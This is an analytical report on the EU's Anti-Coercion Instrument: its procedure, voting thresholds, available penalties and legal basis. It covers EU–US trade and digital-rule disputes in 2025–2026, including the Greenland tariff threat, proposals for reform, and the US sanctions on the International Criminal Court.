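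The definition can arguably be read more broadly. ECFR argued that pressure on companies can change European foreign policy in practice without targeting any government. In 2018 the EU wanted trade with Iran to continue, and American sanctions largely defeated that policy. But a lawyer bringing the case would still have to identify an official act that Washington wanted to stop or obtain, which is difficult if only companies changed their behaviour. The argument is stronger when US officials openly link sanctions to a government decision, such as the approval of a pipeline. Crowell & Moring's *The Anti-Coercion Instrument* suggested that the ACI could provide a European response to Trump's trade policies, whether they took the form of sanctions or tariffs. German industry had asked for the law to cover secondary financial sanctions, but the final text contains no such clause.

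The ACI would not apply if the United States broke a treaty with the EU on limits to AI training without demanding anything of the EU. However serious the breach, Washington would not be using trade or investment to obtain a European decision. The EU could still respond under general international law, but it would need a different power in EU law. Asset freezes and similar sanctions would require a unanimous vote of the member states. But if Washington threatened tariffs to stop the EU from condemning the breach, the threat could count as coercion, because a statement of position is an act under the regulation.

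### The procedure and its deadlines

The Commission can examine a foreign measure on its own initiative or on request, and should normally finish within four months. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council to confirm the finding. The Council has eight weeks to act, or longer if it explains the delay to the Commission, but should normally take no more than ten weeks in total.

The Commission then calls on the country to stop and, if the Council agrees, can also demand that it repair the damage. The Commission must give the country a proper opportunity to negotiate, and the two sides can use a mediator or an international tribunal. The Commission must also consult or cooperate with other countries under similar pressure, so the EU could coordinate its response with Canada or Japan.

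The EU can impose penalties only if these efforts fail within a reasonable period, the penalties are necessary to protect European rights and interests, and they serve the EU's overall interest, including that of its companies and consumers. The Commission normally has up to six months to assess these conditions. It must ask businesses how possible penalties would affect them, and a committee of national officials then votes. The penalties normally take effect within three months of adoption, which gives the other country a last chance to stop. If that country has only made a threat, the penalties take effect when it carries out the threat.

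The table shows how long the process could take. The fast case uses assumed figures for a Commission and Council that agree and act quickly. The slow case uses the normal maximum for each stage that has one, and assumes that the committee is divided and the Commission goes to an appeal committee.

| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's examination | 4 weeks | 17 weeks |
| Council's decision | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
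| Talks and choice of measures | 4 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Committee vote, with 14 days' notice | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Appeal committee | None | 13 weeks |
| Wait before measures apply | 1 week | 13 weeks |
| Total | 13 weeks | 81 weeks |

The slow case takes more than a year and a half. It could last longer, because the deadlines are only indicative and leave room to slow or stop the procedure, according to the German Marshall Fund. Even the fast case takes three months, which is too long for a government that has days to answer an ultimatum. The Commission could save time by preparing measures during the talks. The German Marshall Fund also thinks opening an examination would itself be a major political signal. For plain tariffs, the EU has other laws that can work faster, according to *The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Houthoff.

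### Two rounds of voting

The Council needs a qualified majority to find that coercion exists. At least 55% of member states must vote in favour, which means 15 of the 27, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Thirteen countries can therefore block the finding. So can a smaller group with more than 35% of the population, as long as it has at least four members.

Germany (roughly 84 million people), Italy (59 million) and Romania (19 million) have 36% of the EU's population of about 450 million, but three countries are too few to block a decision. They could block it if Ireland, with 5 million people, joined them. The 13 smallest countries could also block a decision, with only about a tenth of the EU's population. Abstaining has the same effect as voting no because only votes in favour count.

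A qualified majority is still easier to reach than the unanimity that EU foreign policy sanctions require, and no single country, such as Hungary, could veto the ACI's use. Szczepański reports that Niclas Poitiers of the think tank Bruegel argued that this made the ACI a more believable deterrent.

Once the Council has found coercion and talks have failed, a committee of national officials votes on the penalties under the same majority rule. The Commission must adopt the penalties if a qualified majority supports them and cannot adopt them if a qualified majority opposes them. Often neither side will have enough votes. *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011), which sets the European Union's general rules for such committees, would then let the Commission go ahead in most areas. The ACI forbids this, so a group such as Germany, Italy, Romania and Ireland could accept that coercion exists and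 still block the penalties.

The Commission can then revise its plan or take it to an appeal committee, where the member states vote again. If the appeal committee is also divided, the Commission may adopt the penalties. Opponents would need a qualified majority of their own to block them.

| Vote | Support needed | What opponents need |
|---|---|---|
| Council's finding of coercion | 15 countries with 65% of the population | 13 countries, or at least four with more than 35% of the population |
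| Committee vote on penalties | The same | The same |
| Appeal committee | No minimum, if the Commission is willing to act | 15 countries with 65% of the population |

Houthoff says the second stage effectively lets member states block penalties. But under the text of the two regulations, a minority can delay penalties, not block them, if the Commission is determined to impose them. In practice, the Commission would be reluctant to override such a minority. Under the ACI's preamble, it should seek the widest possible support and avoid going against any predominant view among the governments. Imposing penalties on the United States over the objections of Germany and Italy would also be a large political risk. *Forging a geopolitical union* (Schaupp, 2025) concludes that the member states keep ultimate control.

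Governments also vote on ending the penalties, so a minority that wants to keep them could slow their removal. In an emergency, the Commission can suspend the penalties for up to two months without waiting for a vote.

### The available measures

The regulation lists ten categories of penalty. The table groups them by area.

| Area | What the EU can do |
|---|---|
| Goods | Raise duties, set quotas, restrict imports, exports or transit, and limit payments for goods |
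| Public procurement | Exclude bidders and products from public contracts, or mark down their bids |
| Services | Restrict trade in services |
| Investment | Limit access for foreign direct investment |
| Finance | Restrict banking, insurance and access to EU capital markets |
| Intellectual property | Reduce the protection of patents, copyrights and other rights, or limit their commercial use |
| Product rules | Restrict sales of goods covered by EU laws on chemicals, food safety, and animal and plant health |

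Marking down a bid is milder than excluding it. Suppose an American company offers to supply a hospital's computers for €100 million and a European rival asks €110 million. If price is the only criterion and the EU sets an adjustment of 20%, the hospital must treat the American bid as €120 million. The European company wins, and the hospital pays €10 million more.

The EU can also restrict exports, including those of goods already under export control. Houthoff's example is the chipmaking machinery of the Dutch company ASML. The 2021 proposal listed exclusion from EU research programmes as a possible measure. The final list omits it, but the Commission can use other laws to restrict research funding at the same time.

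Penalties could hurt American companies most in services and public contracts, according to the German Marshall Fund, because the United States sells more to the EU in both areas than it buys. European customers would also suffer. A company that keeps its data with an American cloud provider cannot easily move it. The Commission has to consider whether such customers have alternatives, and it must favour the measures most likely to end the coercion and do the least damage within the EU.

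Many American companies serve Europe through subsidiaries in countries such as Ireland, and the EU normally treats a subsidiary with substantial operations in the EU as European. The Commission can still extend restrictions on services or investment to an American-owned subsidiary if the measures would otherwise be too easy to avoid. It can target a company or person by name only if they have links to the foreign government, for example because the government owns more than half of the company or directs its actions. Most large American technology companies and banks would not meet that test, but restrictions on a whole sector could reach them.

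Existing businesses have some further protection. When a measure affects licences or product approvals, the Commission must first consider limiting it to new applications, then to pending ones. It can affect those already granted only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission also cannot interfere with official decisions based on scientific evidence, so it could not order regulators to declare an American medicine unsafe.

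### The law of countermeasures

A government may always respond to an unfriendly act with an unfriendly but lawful act, such as withholding optional aid. Lawyers call this retorsion. Many penalties under the ACI go beyond retorsion because they would break legal obligations. For example, if the EU raises a duty above the maximum it has promised other WTO members, it breaks an obligation to the United States and needs a legal justification. For that justification, the regulation relies on the law of countermeasures, part of the customary law that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001.

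A state may take countermeasures only against a state that has already broken an obligation to it, and only to make that state stop or repair the damage. Before acting, it must normally ask the other state to comply and offer to negotiate. The measures must be proportionate to the injury and should be reversible as far as possible, and the state must end them once the other complies. The ACI follows these rules closely by including a demand to stop, an offer of talks and a duty to lift penalties when the coercion ends.

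Under the regulation, penalties must be proportionate and must not exceed the level of injury, though the gravity of the coercion also matters. If American duties cost European exporters €2 billion, European measures that cost American companies €20 billion would almost certainly be excessive. The German Marshall Fund warns that this limit may weaken deterrence against a government that is willing to accept economic losses for political gain.

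The EU can cancel a duty overnight, but letting European manufacturers use an American patent without the owner's permission is harder to reverse. Even if the EU later restored the patent protection, those manufacturers would already have built factories and learned how to make the product.

The requirement of a prior breach causes the most legal difficulty. The regulation says that serious economic coercion is unlawful under customary law, and cites a 1970 UN declaration against using economic pressure to subordinate another state's sovereign rights. Baetens and Bronckers call this position controversial in *The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument* (Leiden Law Blog). States routinely put economic pressure on each other, and the law does not define exactly where bargaining becomes coercion. If an American measure were harsh but lawful, the EU could use only penalties that did not breach its own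 obligations.

EU countermeasures may also conflict with WTO rules. WTO members have agreed to take complaints about breaches of those rules to the organization's dispute procedure instead of retaliating on their own. The Commission argues that this promise does not cover coercion, because coercion breaks general international law and WTO panels have no power to rule on it. Critics can accept this argument and still object that a discriminatory European duty would breach WTO rules whatever its purpose, and that a panel might refuse to excuse it on grounds from outside the WTO agreements. This objection is weaker where the EU has made no WTO commitment, as with some public contracts.

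A further objection is that the ACI also requires action from countries that the coercion did not target. If Washington threatened France over its digital tax, France would be the injured state, but German and Polish customs officers would also have to collect the EU's retaliatory duties. According to the regulation's preamble, coercing one member affects the whole EU. Jackson and Paddeu (2025), in *‘To deter and counteract economic coercion’*, reply that economic effects on other members are not the same as a legal injury to them. They examine four possible justifications, including that other members act on France's behalf and that the EU has a special status in international law, and find none that would justify every measure the ACI allows.

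The objection applies only where the EU's retaliation breaks an international obligation and the coercion targets a single member state. The EU would therefore have a better legal case for retaliating if the United States demanded changes to an EU-wide law on online platforms than if it threatened one country over a digital tax. Threats over digital taxes helped bring about the ACI.

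## The Anti-Coercion Instrument and the United States, 2025 and 2026

President Trump returned to office in January 2025, just over a year after the ACI took effect, and soon began threatening the EU with tariffs. The EU is not known to have used the instrument against the United States, or anyone else, by early December 2026. Von Daniels noted in *Positioning the Anti-Coercion Instrument in the Greenland Crisis* (2026) that the EU had never used it as of January that year. In November, Zurstrassen and Schaupp wrote in *Europe needs new trade tools* (2026) that the real question was whether member states could agree to use it. When the EU prepared to retaliate, it relied on its ordinary trade laws.

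### The 2025 tariffs and the July deal

| 2025 | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| March | Put 25% duties on steel and aluminium | Announced duties on up to €26 billion of American goods |
| April | Announced a 20% duty on most EU goods, then cut it to 10% for 90 days | Approved duties on €21 billion of goods, then suspended them |
| May | Threatened a 50% duty from 1 June, then postponed it | Consulted companies on a second list, worth €95 billion |
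| 12 July | Threatened a 30% duty from 1 August | Approved a combined list worth €93 billion on 24 July |
| 27 July | Agreed to a 15% duty on most EU goods | Suspended the combined list for six months |

The second list shrank to €72 billion after the consultation, which brought the total to €93 billion. The second list included aircraft, cars and bourbon. The €93 billion is the value of the trade affected, not of the duties. At an assumed average rate of 25%, the duties would have come to about €23 billion a year if Europeans had kept buying the same goods.

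The steel duties did not clearly meet the ACI's definition of coercion, because Trump presented them as protection for American industry. The July threat came closer, because he was using it to get better terms. France wanted to keep the ACI ready. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said on 13 July that the law was meant for extraordinary situations and that the EU had not reached that point. Later that month, several governments, including previously reluctant Germany, were willing to consider using it if the talks failed.

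The talks produced a deal largely on American terms. The EU promised to remove its duties on American industrial goods and to buy $750 billion of American energy, while European steel still faced a 50% duty. The day after the deal, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended it as being about security and Ukraine as well as trade. European governments relied on American weapons and intelligence for Ukraine's defence, and a trade war could have put both at risk.

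### Pressure over digital rules

In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries that tax or regulate digital services and to limit exports of American chips and technology to them. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Europeans would not accept threats. President Macron said that sanctions on European companies over the EU's digital laws would amount to coercion and require a response, according to Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference*. Schild argues in *US Coercion and EU Responses* that the American threats fit the ACI's definition of coercion. The argument is stronger here than for steel, because Washington was openly demanding changes to European laws.

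Canada had faced a similar threat in June, when Trump broke off trade talks over its digital services tax. The Canadian government withdrew the tax two days later.

The Commission kept enforcing EU rules against US technology companies, fining Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 and X €120 million in December. After the second fine, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, naming SAP, Spotify and Mistral among others. A week later, the State Department barred four campaigners and Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's digital rules, from entering the United States. The threat to service companies could count as coercion under the ACI, but the entry bans probably could not because they did not affect trade or investment.

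The fines show that the EU could resist some American pressure without retaliating. But nobody outside the Commission can tell whether the fines would have been larger or come sooner without the American threats.

### The Greenland threat

On 5 January 2026 Trump said that the United States needed Greenland, an autonomous territory of Denmark, for its security. At Denmark's request, eight European countries joined a reconnaissance mission in Greenland. They sent 36 soldiers. Von Daniels thinks they kept the number small to avoid provoking Washington.

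Trump responded on 17 January by announcing a 10% duty from 1 February on goods from Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway and the UK. The duty would rise to 25% on 1 June and last until the United States had a deal to buy Greenland. Six of the eight countries were EU members. The threat fitted the ACI's definition of coercion unusually well, because Trump was threatening trade measures against named countries to obtain a political decision unrelated to trade.

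The ACI could not have stopped the February duties. Von Daniels calculated that the EU would have to start the procedure within two weeks to have countermeasures in four to six months. The €93 billion list was much closer to use, because its duties would apply when their suspension ended on 7 February unless the EU extended it. The European Parliament could also refuse to approve the July deal, and on 21 January it stopped work on the deal.

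Von Daniels also considered freezing the assets of American officials or companies. The EU can adopt such sanctions quickly, but only if every member state agrees. She thought measures against a few individuals would be mostly symbolic, while sanctions on the administration or on large companies could provoke retaliation that hurt Europe more than the United States. With the ACI, the EU could increase pressure gradually and coordinate with Canada and Japan.

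Macron said he would ask the EU to activate the ACI. Bernd Lange, the German Social Democrat who chairs the Parliament's trade committee, and Valérie Hayer, who leads its liberal group, also called for its use. European business representatives urged a forceful response. Merz wanted to avoid escalation and observed that American tariffs affected France less than Germany. The Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, called the tariffs a mistake but suggested that they resulted from a misunderstanding. When EU ambassadors met on 18 January, the tariff list had more support than the ACI.

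Norway and the UK are outside the EU, so the ACI would not have protected them. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said a tariff war was in nobody's interest.

### Why Trump dropped the tariffs

Trump withdrew the threat in Davos on 21 January, after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte. He said they had agreed on a framework for a future deal on Greenland and the Arctic. Denmark and Greenland maintained that sovereignty was not negotiable.

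The Berlin think tank GPPi concludes from the episode that the threat to use the ACI worked and that Trump responds to pressure. The timing fits this reading, since calls to use the ACI came days before he backed down. But the Commission had not opened an examination, several governments were known to be hesitant, and any penalties were months away.

The fall in financial markets was a more immediate warning. On 20 January, the first day of American trading after the announcement, the S&P 500 share index fell by about 2%, and the dollar and US government bonds lost value. Trump withdrew the tariffs the next day. He had also reduced his tariffs in April 2025 after a fall in the bond market. Some Republican senators opposed the Greenland plan too, and Rutte's framework let Trump present the retreat as a success.

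Market pressure combined with a face-saving agreement probably best explains why the threat ended when it did. Possible European retaliation is part of that explanation, because investors had reason to fear a trade war only if Europe might respond. The EU duties due to take effect on 7 February were a more concrete reason for that fear than an ACI case that had not begun. The Greenland episode is therefore better evidence for the value of a prepared tariff list than for the value of the ACI. After the threat ended, the Commission moved to extend the list's suspension for another six months.

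### The Supreme Court's ruling and the summer of 2026

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. Trump had used this law, the main US sanctions statute, to impose the across-the-board tariffs of April 2025. The ruling left intact the president's power to freeze assets and forbid transactions, so he can still use the act to put a European company on the SDN list.

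The president's other tariff powers are slower or less precise. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows a general duty of up to 15%, but only for 150 days unless Congress extends it. Section 301 allows duties on a single country, but only after an investigation. Another law allows duties on particular industries, such as steel, after a national security investigation. A president who wanted to punish Denmark over Greenland could no longer rely on emergency tariffs with two weeks' notice. An investigation lasting several months would give the EU time to begin an ACI case before any duty applied.

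Trump replaced the emergency tariffs with a 10% duty under Section 122. The duty took effect on 24 February and was due to expire in July. Shortly before it expired, the EU was preparing to accept new American tariffs, according to Euronews' *EU set to bow to fresh US tariffs after current regime lapses* (2026).

The EU also gave final approval to its side of the July 2025 deal, but added safeguards (Law360, *EU Implements US Trade Deal, With Safeguards*). The Commission can respond if a surge of American imports harms European producers. It can also suspend concessions on American steel and aluminium if the United States still charges tariffs above 15% on products made from European steel and aluminium on 31 December 2026, according to European Business Magazine's *Germany Backs France on US-Style Tariffs*. This penalty is narrower than the ACI, but it has a set date and doesn't require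 the EU to prove coercion.

American pressure on European laws continued. In June the US Trade Representative opened a Section 301 investigation of Germany over the prices it pays for new medicines. Duties meant to make Germany change its pricing rules would resemble the earlier threats over France's digital tax. In August Washington complained about EU laws that make companies check their supply chains for environmental damage and human rights abuses. The EU had already narrowed these laws under pressure from businesses, but the United States said the changes did not go far enough, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026). Washington also accused the EU of helping China evade American tariffs.

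### Tariffs on buyers of Russian energy

A sanctions bill then raised the possibility that the EU and the United States would clash over an aim they share. On 7 August 2026, US senators voted 86 to 11 for the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act, and House members introduced their own version three days later. Hlaváček explains in *Europe and US Need a Plan for Economic Friendly Fire* (2026) that the bill would require tariffs of up to 100% on imports from certain countries that buy Russian oil or gas or help Russia evade sanctions. The criteria include making new purchases of Russian crude oil or natural gas and being among the five largest importers. The president could waive the tariffs in the national interest.

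For gas, a country would escape the duties if it bought less than 15% of Russia's annual gas exports and had taken "significant steps" to buy less. If Russia exported 120 billion cubic metres of gas a year and Belgium bought 6 billion, Belgium's share would be 5%. That is below the limit, but Washington would still have to decide whether Belgium's steps to buy less were significant.

That second condition makes an ACI case easier to argue than one over ordinary secondary sanctions, which target companies. Under the bill, Washington would judge a government's policy and tax that country's exports if the policy fell short. But cutting the money that pays for Russia's war is clearly an internationally recognized concern, which the EU must take into account. Hlaváček accepts this but thinks the EU would still have to examine how severe and intrusive the pressure was.

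The practical conflict over gas may be short. EU law ends imports of Russian liquefied gas under long-term contracts on 1 January 2027 and pipeline imports nine months later, with a possible one-month delay to fill storage. But European companies were buying Russian liquefied gas at record levels in 2026, after the war on Iran disrupted other supplies. Hlaváček is more concerned about the precedent. If the method spread, access to the American market might depend on European decisions about energy contracts or infrastructure suppliers. In Hlaváček's view, the EU would then have to decide whether its principle against coercion depends on who applies the pressure.

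### Why the EU held back

Von Daniels gives two possible explanations for the EU's restraint in January 2026. Some governments feared that a dispute would end American support for a ceasefire in Ukraine or split NATO, and the EU may also have been preparing a response in secret. The evidence for the first explanation is stronger. Šefčovič had linked the 2025 deal to security, and Merz publicly preferred a milder response than Macron. Secret planning could explain the restraint in January but not why the EU left the ACI unused in earlier and later disputes.

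Von Daniels questions whether caution protected the alliance. She argues that if Trump was ready to act against Denmark, Europeans could not safely assume that his security guarantees would survive. But a government that doubts American guarantees may still want to keep them for as long as possible, especially if it borders Russia.

Another explanation is that coercion affects EU members unevenly, and a government that faces no pressure itself has less reason to risk retaliation for another. The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, published in November 2026, presents a dataset of 27 publicly documented episodes of coercion against EU members since 2016. Twelve of the EU's 27 members do not appear in it. In the broadest episode, only seven members were directly targeted or particularly exposed, while the Council needs 15 to find that coercion exists.

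The six EU members that Trump threatened over Greenland have about 43% of the EU's population. For a qualified majority, they would have needed nine more countries with about 100 million people between them. Spain, Poland and Romania together have enough people, and any six other members could have provided the remaining votes. But the six did not agree. Germany, the largest, was one of the most hesitant and could have joined Italy in a blocking minority.

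Exposure therefore does not reliably predict how a country will vote. A targeted country may oppose retaliation because it has the most to lose, while an untargeted one may support it on principle. The dataset also does not explain why the EU did not use the ACI in 2025, when American tariffs hit all 27 members. The shared dependence on American protection fits both years better. Uneven exposure makes agreement even harder, and it matters more when the coercion comes from China, on which Europe does not rely for defence.

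Horn adds in *Antitvångsinstrumentet* that the consequences of using the ACI are hard to predict and would affect some members more than others. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, would suffer more than Bulgaria from restrictions on digital services. Even a government that wanted to help Denmark might therefore resist the most effective penalties.

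### What simulations say about countermeasures

In *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance*, Wolf (2026) simulated a trade conflict for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank. The model covers China, not the United States, but it tests whether the EU should answer a trade restriction with the same restriction, an assumption common to both cases.

China moves first by making its exports of advanced equipment to the EU more expensive, in order to force an unspecified political concession. The EU can give in or impose equal restrictions on its own exports of advanced equipment to China. Each side will accept only a certain loss of income, and each knows the other's limit. The losses come from a model of world trade based on 2022 data.

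Some assumed figures illustrate the logic of Wolf's game. Suppose the EU will accept an extra loss of 0.3% of its income to avoid giving in. If a mild Chinese restriction would make retaliation cost the EU 0.2%, the EU retaliates. If a severe one would raise that cost to 0.4%, the EU gives in. China therefore needs the severe restriction to make the EU give in, and that restriction costs China itself, say, 0.9% of its income. If China will accept a loss of 1%, it imposes the restriction and the EU gives in. If China will accept only 0.7%, it doesn't try to coerce the EU.

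Wolf compared three responses:

| EU response | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Equal limits on exports of advanced equipment | The EU loses more income than China at every level, and the gap grows as the limits tighten |
| The same limits, with allies joining in | Losses are much more even, and China can lose more if the limits are very strict |
| Duties on simpler Chinese manufactures | China bears the largest loss, and coercion pays only if it will accept far more damage than the EU |

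The third response works because China needs the European market for goods it produces in excess, such as steel and aluminium. Allied support also helps, but the EU's trading partners lose if they join the retaliation, whereas they gain slightly if the EU retaliates alone. Wolf infers that the EU would have to offer them substantial compensation to join.

The numbers do not apply to the United States, which sells Europe more services and less steel. But the lesson about choosing a different target strengthens the argument for the EU to restrict American services instead of matching duties on goods.

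The model also omits much of what restrained European governments in 2026, since it leaves out NATO and includes only economic losses. It assumes that both sides know each other's limits, so a country never makes a threat that will fail. The model therefore could not produce Trump's retreat over Greenland. Wolf acknowledges that imperfect information should be added, as should the risk that misjudgements lead to escalation.

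### Can an unused threat deter?

Defenders of the ACI reply that a deterrent succeeds when nobody has to use it. Horn considers deterrence the ACI's most useful function. US officials may have abandoned some plans because of it, and such cases would leave no public trace. A list of threats the United States did make therefore cannot measure the instrument's full effect.

The threats that did occur still count against a strong version of this argument. After the law took effect, Trump threatened the EU over its trade policy, its digital rules and Greenland, and his administration took up European regulation again within months of his retreat in Davos. Von Daniels thinks the EU would have been in a stronger position against the United States if it had used the ACI earlier and shown that it could do so quickly. She also reports that the administration appeared to regard even discussion of the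 ACI as escalation. That suggests Washington took the instrument seriously, but also that opening a case would have strained relations before the EU imposed any penalty.

GPPi points to China as a model. Trump put very high tariffs on Chinese goods in 2025 and backed down after Beijing retaliated with duties and restrictions on exports of rare earths that American factories needed. This example offers the EU only limited encouragement while its governments disagree about whether to act at all. Wolf warns that exaggerating Europe's resolve is dangerous too, because a determined opponent might respond with more severe measures to break it.

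Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, recommends that member states discuss in advance when they would use the ACI and which measures they would impose. Agreement on these points would make the threat more credible without requiring a new law, but it would probably be easier to reach over China than over the United States.

### Proposals for reform

The Global Trade Policy Observatory proposes that the Commission, not the Council, decide whether coercion has taken place. The Commission would have to begin an examination when published indicators called for one, much as it investigates unfairly cheap imports, and governments would gain more control as a case approached penalties. The paper argues that neither an examination nor a finding of coercion imposes economic costs on the other country, so governments should not need to decide on retaliation at that stage.

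Governments removed a similar power from the Commission's original proposal, and they may be no more willing to grant it now. The American reaction that von Daniels describes also weakens the claim that the early stages are harmless. A formal finding of coercion could anger Washington, and if governments then refused to impose penalties, the EU would have shown publicly that it was divided. The reform would still help when most members agree that coercion exists but a few want to avoid saying so.

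France and Germany proposed a faster instrument on 5 October 2026. It would restrict access to the EU market for countries that undermine fair market conditions by political or economic means. The Straits Times' *France, Germany push for EU rapid-response trade tool* (2026) reports that countermeasures proposed by the Commission would take effect unless a qualified majority of members opposed them, and that German officials said this could take days. Opponents would therefore need a qualified majority from the start, whereas under the ACI they need one only in the appeal committee.

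The paper also calls for an inventory of possible retaliation and of Europe's own weak points, so that officials would not have to improvise in a crisis. Its strongest measure is a "kill switch", an immediate cut-off from the EU market (Internationale Politik Quarterly, *EU China Policy Finally Gets a Franco-German Steering*, 2026). According to Eyal's *Why a ‘killer switch’ to tackle Europe’s trade issues with China* (2026), EU leaders supported stronger trade tools later in October but did not agree on what a cut-off would involve. The Commission planned to present its proposals, including a kill switch against economic coercion, on 9 December, according to Euronews' *What's in the EU's new China trade package* (2026).

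The proposals mainly concern China, whose trade surplus with the EU exceeds €360 billion. European Business Magazine interprets Germany's change of position as a sign that American tariffs have exhausted German exporters' patience. The plan only partly supports this view. It names no country, so the EU could use the new law against the United States, but its complaints about dumping, subsidies and restrictions on currency exchange describe Chinese practices much better than American ones.

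Zurstrassen and Schaupp support new laws to reduce dependence on single suppliers and to investigate trade distortions, but they think the EU already has the law it needs against coercion and lacks only the will to use it. New instruments may also not be usable until well into 2027, because governments and the European Parliament must approve them. But voting rules can affect political will. Under the French-German plan, a hesitant government could let a measure pass without voting for it and tell Washington it had not supported the decision. Internationale Politik Quarterly expects governments to be reluctant to give the Commission that much power.

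The Commission has also been preparing a solidarity mechanism for members that face coercion or trade retaliation. It would address the uneven costs in the Observatory's dataset. If an American tariff cost Danish exporters €1 billion and members shared the loss in proportion to the size of their economies, Denmark would bear only about €20 million. Denmark could then resist for longer, and other members would have a direct interest in ending the coercion. Wolf recommends compensation for similar reasons.

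Money is the main obstacle. The mechanism would need funding while governments were still arguing over the next long-term budget, according to Chen (2026), in *EU is reportedly developing 'solidarity instrument' amid trade differences with China*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Bloomberg. In October, after pressure from Germany, Ireland, which was chairing the Council, proposed cutting the planned budget for 2028 to 2034. Compensation could cover commercial losses, such as a Danish exporter's tariff costs, but it could not replace American air defences or intelligence if Washington withdrew them.

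## US sanctions on the International Criminal Court, 2025 and 2026

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Its 125 member states include every EU country but not the United States or Israel. On 9 October 2026 the US government put the Court itself on the SDN list. European companies that supply the Court must now decide whether to keep working for it. The European Commission must decide whether to bring these sanctions under the Blocking Statute, and had not done so by 4 December.

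### From the prosecutor to the whole Court

In November 2024 the Court issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza. Under its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, the Court can try anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory, and Palestine joined in 2015. The same rule could apply to American soldiers serving in member states. The US government argues that no international court may try citizens of a country that has not accepted its jurisdiction. The law professor Marc Weller responds in *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) that any country may already try foreigners for the gravest crimes, wherever they were committed, so countries can also give that power to a shared court.

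President Trump signed Executive Order 14203, *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court* (The White House, 2025), on 6 February 2025. It allows sanctions on foreigners who take part in or support the Court's investigations of Americans and of citizens of certain allies, chiefly Israel. The table shows whom the administration listed and when the general licence for ending or continuing business with them expires.

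| Date | Added to the SDN list | Licence ends |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor | No licence |
| 5 June 2025 | Four judges, including Beti Hohler of Slovenia | 8 July 2025 |
| 9 July 2025 | Francesca Albanese, UN expert on the Palestinian territories | 8 August 2025 |
| 20 August 2025 | Judges Nicolas Guillou and Kimberly Prost, and both deputy prosecutors | 19 September 2025 |
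| 4 September 2025 | Three Palestinian human rights groups | 4 October 2025 |
| 18 December 2025 | Judges Gocha Lordkipanidze and Erdenebalsuren Damdin | 17 January 2026 |
| 18 August 2026 | Tomoko Akane, the Court's president, and Abdoulaye Seye, a senior trial lawyer | 17 September 2026 |
| 9 October 2026 | The Court | 7 April 2027 |

By September 2026 the US sanctions list included nine of the Court's 18 judges and four other officials, according to *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump* (Duval, 2026). When Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the August listings, he warned that more measures might follow until the Court could no longer target Americans, according to the law firm Willkie's *United States sanctions two ICC officials and issues new general license* (2026). In October he said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC."

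Listing individual officials had not frozen the Court's own property. The October listing also freezes any Court property that US persons hold, as Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026) explains.

Companies outside the United States could be liable for sending the Court's dollars through New York. Even if they work for the Court only in euros, OFAC could list them for giving it "material support", according to Baker McKenzie's *OFAC publishes regulations to implement the executive order*.

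### What ends on 7 April 2027

OFAC published four general licences with the listing. OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026) gives their subjects:

| Licence | Subject |
|---|---|
| General License 13 | Certain transactions involving the Court |
| General License 14 | Telecommunications and enterprise software |
| General License 15 | Pension payments |
| General License 16 | Certain detainees of the Court |

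The April date applies to the broadest of them, which, judging by its subject, must be General License 13. *США временно разрешили ряд финопераций с МУС* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, quotes the text. The licence permits transactions ordinarily needed to maintain or wind down operations, contracts and other agreements involving the Court until 12:01 a.m. Washington time on 7 April 2027. An American insurer can therefore keep an existing policy with the Court in force until then, but would need a new licence afterwards. Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor* also ties the date to only one of the exemptions.

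General License 13 is more generous than its predecessors. The licences for listed individuals lasted about a month and only allowed companies to wind down their business with them. Several of these licences, such as OFAC's *General License No. 1* (2025), also required companies to pay any money they owed into a frozen account in the United States. The licence for the Court lasts 180 days and allows suppliers to continue doing business with it or to wind that business down.

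DAWN (2026), an American human rights group that is suing the administration, interprets the licences more strictly, concluding in its statement on the listing that banking, insurance, procurement and salaries remain prohibited. The quoted text does not support that reading for the first six months, when payments under existing contracts seem to be allowed. The reading may be accurate after April, unless OFAC extends the licence.

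The listing took legal effect on 9 October, although European officials often say that Washington has delayed the sanctions. A general licence suspends most of the listing's consequences. OFAC can extend the licence or withdraw it early, so the US government can use its expiry date to bargain. Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions against the ICC*, calls this arrangement a six-month ultimatum to the Court and its supporters.

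### Life on the list

Most of the sanctioned officials live in the Netherlands, and several are citizens of allied countries. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Karim Khan, the Court's prosecutor, had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider, and that his British bank accounts were blocked. Microsoft later said it had never stopped serving the Court as a whole.

Guillou, a French judge, told Le Monde in November 2025 that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. He had booked a hotel in France through the American website Expedia, which cancelled the booking within hours and cited the sanctions. He could not use Visa, Mastercard or American Express cards. He said some European banks close sanctioned people's accounts even when no dollars are involved. Prost, a Canadian judge, told the Associated Press that she had lost access to her credit cards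 and the e-books she had bought.

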